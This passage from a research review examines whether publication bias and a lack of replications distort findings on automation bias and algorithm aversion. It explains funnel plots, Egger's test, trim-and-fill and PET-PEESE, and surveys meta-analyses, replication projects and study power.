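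Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias and that getting people to verify advice is more promising. The maze experiments suggest that the two approaches can work together, since a good explanation makes advice easier to verify. A language model's fluent justification is probably more like the written directions or the arguments for exam answers than the highlighted route, because a reader has to redo much of the work to find a flaw. A link to the exact line of a document cited for a claim may be closer to the highlighted route, at least when reading that line would reveal the mistake.

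## What unpublished studies and missing replications may hide

Automation bias and the drop in people's use of an algorithm after they see its results would very likely still appear if unpublished studies were included. But leaving those studies out may have distorted the published sizes of both effects, and the usual statistical tests can't show by how much. Outside teams have repeated few of the original experiments.

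Missing results are a problem throughout social science. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which reports on the large replication project SCORE, estimates that about 90% of 3,066 results in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant. Researchers are unlikely to predict correctly that often, so many nonsignificant results were probably never published.

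### How the tests look for missing studies

Suppose the true effect is d = 0.20 in every experiment, and journals publish only significant results in the expected direction. The published averages then depend on the size of the experiment:

| People per group | Standard error | Average published d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

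Selective publication of significant results exaggerates effects less in larger experiments, because a very large experiment reaches significance nearly every time if the effect is real. The common tests for publication bias check for this link between sample size and reported effect.

A **funnel plot** shows each study as a dot, placed further right for a larger effect and higher up for a smaller standard error. If no studies are missing, the dots form an upside-down funnel, because small studies scatter widely on both sides of the average. In the example, the lower left of the funnel would be empty.

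**Egger's test** fits a line that predicts each study's effect from its standard error and checks whether the slope differs from zero. In the example, the published effect rises by about 0.20 for every 0.10 increase in the standard error.

**Trim-and-fill** estimates the missing studies. It removes the most extreme studies from the crowded side of the funnel, recalculates the average, and repeats this until the two sides match. It then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the empty side, and averages the whole set.

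**PET-PEESE** extends a line or curve to a standard error of zero, where an infinitely large study would be:

PET: effect = a + b × standard error

PEESE: effect = a + b × standard error²

The corrected effect is a, and b only describes the asymmetry. With one study from each row of the table, weighted by precision, PET gives 0.10 and PEESE gives 0.19. PEESE does better here because the exaggeration almost disappears among large studies, a pattern a straight line can't reproduce. PET does better when the true effect is zero, so researchers usually start with PET and switch to PEESE only if PET's value of a differs significantly from zero.

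### Why varied effects weaken all of them

These methods work best when every study estimates the same effect, and studies of people's reactions to AI do not. In Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.50. With that much variation, results from experiments with 50 people per group would have a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for experiments with 800 per group. The funnel plot would therefore look almost like a column, and a gap left by missing studies would be very hard to see.

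Small studies may also differ from large ones in what they examine. Radiologists are harder to recruit than online workers, so experiments on them tend to be smaller. If radiologists defer to a machine more or less than online workers do, the funnel plot will be lopsided even if every study has been published.

Publication bias can be harder to detect in research on preference, because journals may welcome both surprising aversion and surprising appreciation. Suppose nobody has any preference, every experiment has 50 people per group, and journals publish only significant results, in either direction. Half of the published effects would average about 0.47 and the other half about −0.47. The overall average would be zero and the funnel would be symmetrical, so Egger's test would not detect the bias. A meta-analyst would wrongly conclude that true effects vary with a standard deviation of about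 0.43.

That example is extreme because it requires 95% of the experiments to go unpublished. Less selective publication could still have exaggerated how much preferences vary between settings, and so made the moderators that explain this variation seem more important than they are.

### Tests on preference for humans or AI

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports tests for the three kinds of context in which people preferred humans. One test compares published with unpublished studies, and PET compares small studies with large ones:

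| Context | Published studies, compared with unpublished | Small studies, compared with large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI more capable, personalization necessary | Weaker aversion (b = 0.82, p < .001) | Stronger aversion (b = −2.23, p = .06) |
| AI less capable, personalization necessary | Stronger aversion (b = −0.83, p = .002) | Weaker aversion (b = 1.88, p = .04) |
| AI less capable, personalization unnecessary | Weaker aversion (b = 0.59, p = .14) | Weaker aversion (b = 2.74, p = .26) |

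If journals favoured findings of aversion, published studies should show more aversion than unpublished ones, and small studies more than large ones. None of the three contexts shows both patterns. In the first two, one pattern appears and the other is reversed.

The comparison by publication status is probably the less reliable of the two, because it included so little unpublished work. Of the 83 articles on Qin and colleagues' list, only two come from preprint servers and about nine from conference proceedings. Even if all of these counted as unpublished, one or two articles with unusual results could produce a gap of 0.8 in a single context.

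The funnel plot results are also hard to interpret. Where AI seemed less capable and personalization seemed necessary, the small studies that seem to be missing are those with strong aversion. Qin and colleagues reasonably infer that unreported null results are not the main concern there, and that something other than publication bias may have made the plot lopsided. For example, large studies may have asked about situations that people particularly dislike.

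The supplement gives no corrected average for any context. For the second context it reports a PEESE estimate of 4.90, which is too large to be a corrected d and looks like the slope b. If so, the correction would move average aversion in that context roughly 0.1 further from zero, so publication bias would have hidden some aversion there. Qin and colleagues also seem to have used the slope to decide between PET and PEESE, although the usual rule depends on the intercept a.

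None of these tests shows whether missing studies inflated the average of 0.27 in the contexts where people preferred AI. When Qin and colleagues dropped studies below the median on a quality score, that average was 0.23, and the other three averages ranged from −0.39 to −0.67. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that weak studies didn't create either preference. But the score combines preregistration with power analysis, attention checks and reports of excluded participants, so a study could score well without being preregistered.

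### Tests on performance with AI

For generative AI, small experiments reported larger gains from working with AI than large experiments did. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern for human augmentation (p < .001) but not clearly for human-AI synergy (p = .098). Trim-and-fill added no studies in either case, so the adjusted averages matched the originals.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that publication bias is still possible even though trim-and-fill added no studies. When true effects vary widely, extreme results appear on both sides of the funnel, and trim-and-fill can easily miss a real gap. The two methods also disagreed in *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025), where Egger's test found asymmetry for two of three outcomes but trim-and-fill again added no studies.

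The analysis also excluded preprints, working papers, theses and technical reports, so every result in it had already passed peer review. This keeps out some poor work, but it also leaves out the sources most likely to contain unfavourable results. Removing the 49 experiments that fitted the model worst lowered average augmentation only from 0.53 to 0.45, so the average was not produced by a few outliers. However, this check can't account for studies that were never included.

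The synergy result does not rule out publication bias. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, so the test could easily have missed a moderate asymmetry. The funnel plot could also look symmetric because two biases offset each other. Synergy is measured against the higher of two noisy scores, the human's alone and the AI's alone, which lowers the estimate, especially in small experiments. A preference among journals for small experiments that found synergy would raise it. If both biases were present, they would also partly cancel in the average.

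### What correction did to research on AI in education

Research on AI and learning, a neighbouring field, shows how much correcting for publication bias can change an estimate. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues collected 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses, most of which had reported that AI clearly helps people learn. They found strong evidence of severe publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the average effect by about two thirds, to 0.196 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.323). The prediction interval ran from −1.521 to 1.908, so a new study could plausibly find a large harm or a large benefit.

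This matters for the augmentation estimate because the two literatures overlap. Vaccaro and colleagues took their starting studies from twelve earlier reviews, four of which concern generative AI in education. A correction as large as Bartoš and colleagues' would reduce average augmentation from 0.53 to about 0.18. The appropriate correction may differ, since most of the twelve reviews cover other fields, but a possible reduction of this size is reason to take the asymmetry (p < .001) seriously.

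Correcting for publication bias doesn't always shrink an effect so much. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning, combines PET-PEESE with models that estimate how much less often non-significant results get published. It found weak evidence against such bias and an adjusted effect of 0.50, although the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.72.

Correcting for missing studies also cannot repair bad experiments. If the comparisons are unfair, finding the missing studies would only add more unfair comparisons. NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* describes a widely cited meta-analysis of ChatGPT in education that its publisher later retracted. Lawson and colleagues examined that paper and a similar one, and found that most of the underlying studies had not compared ChatGPT with a properly matched control condition.

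### Could missing studies explain the effects away?

Automation bias has too few comparable experiments for these tests. Goddard's pooled estimate that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% comes from four studies, and the two least precise found the largest increases. PET would cut the pooled risk ratio from 1.26 to about 1.01, or almost no effect, while PEESE would cut it to about 1.14. But even on generous assumptions, the interval around the PET figure runs from roughly 0.65 to 1.6, so the correction is nearly worthless. With only four studies, the lack of significant asymmetry is little reassurance either.

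The best single experiments provide clearer evidence, because getting their results by chance would take more failed attempts than anyone has left unpublished. If a monitoring aid had no effect on missed events, a gap as large as the one in Skitka's first experiment would arise less than once in a million attempts. If there were no real effect in Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 3b, a drop in use of the model as large as the one they found would arise less than once in 100,000.

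This argument shows only that the effects exist in those tasks. The typical effect could still be much smaller than the published ones, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledged weaker results from earlier, similar studies. A few unpublished failures would be enough to overturn findings that only just reached significance, such as the benefit of time pressure.

### How many direct replications are there?

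*Replication report resources*, a teaching guide, calls the 2021 experiment by the management accounting researchers Jung and Seiter the only published replication of Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper, though that may be out of date. A companion page, *Selecting a study for replication*, says there is at least one replication and reports that the paper had 1,359 citations as of February 2023. One outside replication is very little for a paper cited so often.

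Repetitions of other experiments are scattered, and the original team often ran them:

| Original finding | Repeated by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People use a model less after seeing its results | Jung and Seiter | Same direction, larger drop |
| People monitor a steadily reliable program poorly | Same group in 1997, with the display moved | Same pattern |
| People follow advice more when it fits a stereotype | Same team, with civil servants | No effect |
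| A general warning reduces errors from wrong AI advice | Same team | Much smaller and not significant |

The 2018 experiments on adjustable forecasts also have an independent replication, in the working paper *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* by Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues. A full search would probably find more, especially in older automation research, where researchers often repeat a task as the starting point for a new question without calling it a replication.

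In the newest attempt, *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues expected algorithm aversion but found appreciation in both of their preregistered studies. Participants received identical advice under different labels, along with feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect.

This is a conceptual replication, because participants weighed advice instead of choosing between their own forecast and a model's. It therefore counts against the already doubtful claim that people penalize machines more than humans for the same errors. It does not count against the drop in use that Jung and Seiter reproduced, because people can use an algorithm less after seeing its mistakes and still prefer its advice to a person's.

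### What the large replication projects covered

None of the large replication projects is known to have tested an experiment on automation bias or algorithm aversion. Some of them came close:

- *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* repeated ten prominent experiments from the journal that published the 2018 work on adjustable forecasts. The topics were inventory, supply chains, queues, forecasting and sourcing.
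- SCORE attempted to replicate 164 papers published from 2009 to 2018. Those dates exclude the cockpit experiments of the 1990s and the 2019 papers on algorithm appreciation and medical AI.
- The Institute for Replication published a check by Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), *Replication Report*, of an experiment on whether advice from AI makes people dishonest. Deer's summary says the original results held up, but the team reanalysed the existing data and did not recruit new participants.
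- FORRT's *Management Science*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists eight studies from that journal, none of them about algorithms. The atlas is incomplete, since it leaves out the journal's own operations project.

SCORE gives a rough idea of what to expect from a finding that no one has tried to replicate. About half of its papers replicated (49.3%), and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, equivalent to a fall in d from about 0.5 to 0.2. The replication was weaker than the original for 80% of the papers that allowed a comparison. Jung and Seiter's result was one of the exceptions. Findings in this field that rest on a single study, including most of the remedies, should be expected to weaken if repeated.

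### Sample size, preregistration and open data

Experiments on algorithm aversion have generally been larger than the classic ones on automation bias. The table shows how large a true effect has to be for a simple comparison of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it:

| People per group | Example | Detectable d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Bahner and colleagues' process-control experiment | 1.2 |
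| 40 | Skitka's first experiment | 0.63 |
| 250 | Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 3b | 0.25 |

Small automation experiments are somewhat better than this suggests, because they often record many decisions from each person, which makes each person's score more reliable. But with 12 people per group, an observed d must reach about 0.85 to be significant. Some newer experiments on wrong AI advice are larger, with thousands of participants in the aircraft and emissions tasks, but experiments on clinicians remain small.

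Whether a study was preregistered depends more on its age than on its topic. The early cockpit experiments were run long before psychologists adopted the practice. Recent work on both effects includes preregistered experiments, such as Antoniou's on economists and chatbots and the last of Vicente and Matute's experiments on warnings. Preregistration makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis after seeing the data, but researchers can still leave disappointing results unpublished.

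According to *An example data analysis*, the data and code from Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper on algorithm aversion are public, which made the reanalysis in *Reproducing the original findings* possible. Data sharing has become more effective in management research. *Reproducibility in Management Science* (Fišar, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that reviewers could fully or largely reproduce more than 95% of articles published under *Management Science*'s 2019 disclosure policy, provided they could get the data and run the software. Raw data would also resolve discrepancies such as those in Skitka's paper.

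A registered report would address the publication problem more directly, because the journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the result. The replication guide uses a checklist for such reports to plan a new test of Study 3b, with 250 Australians in each condition. That sample would give the test a 99% chance of detecting a drop as large as the original and a good chance of detecting a somewhat smaller one.
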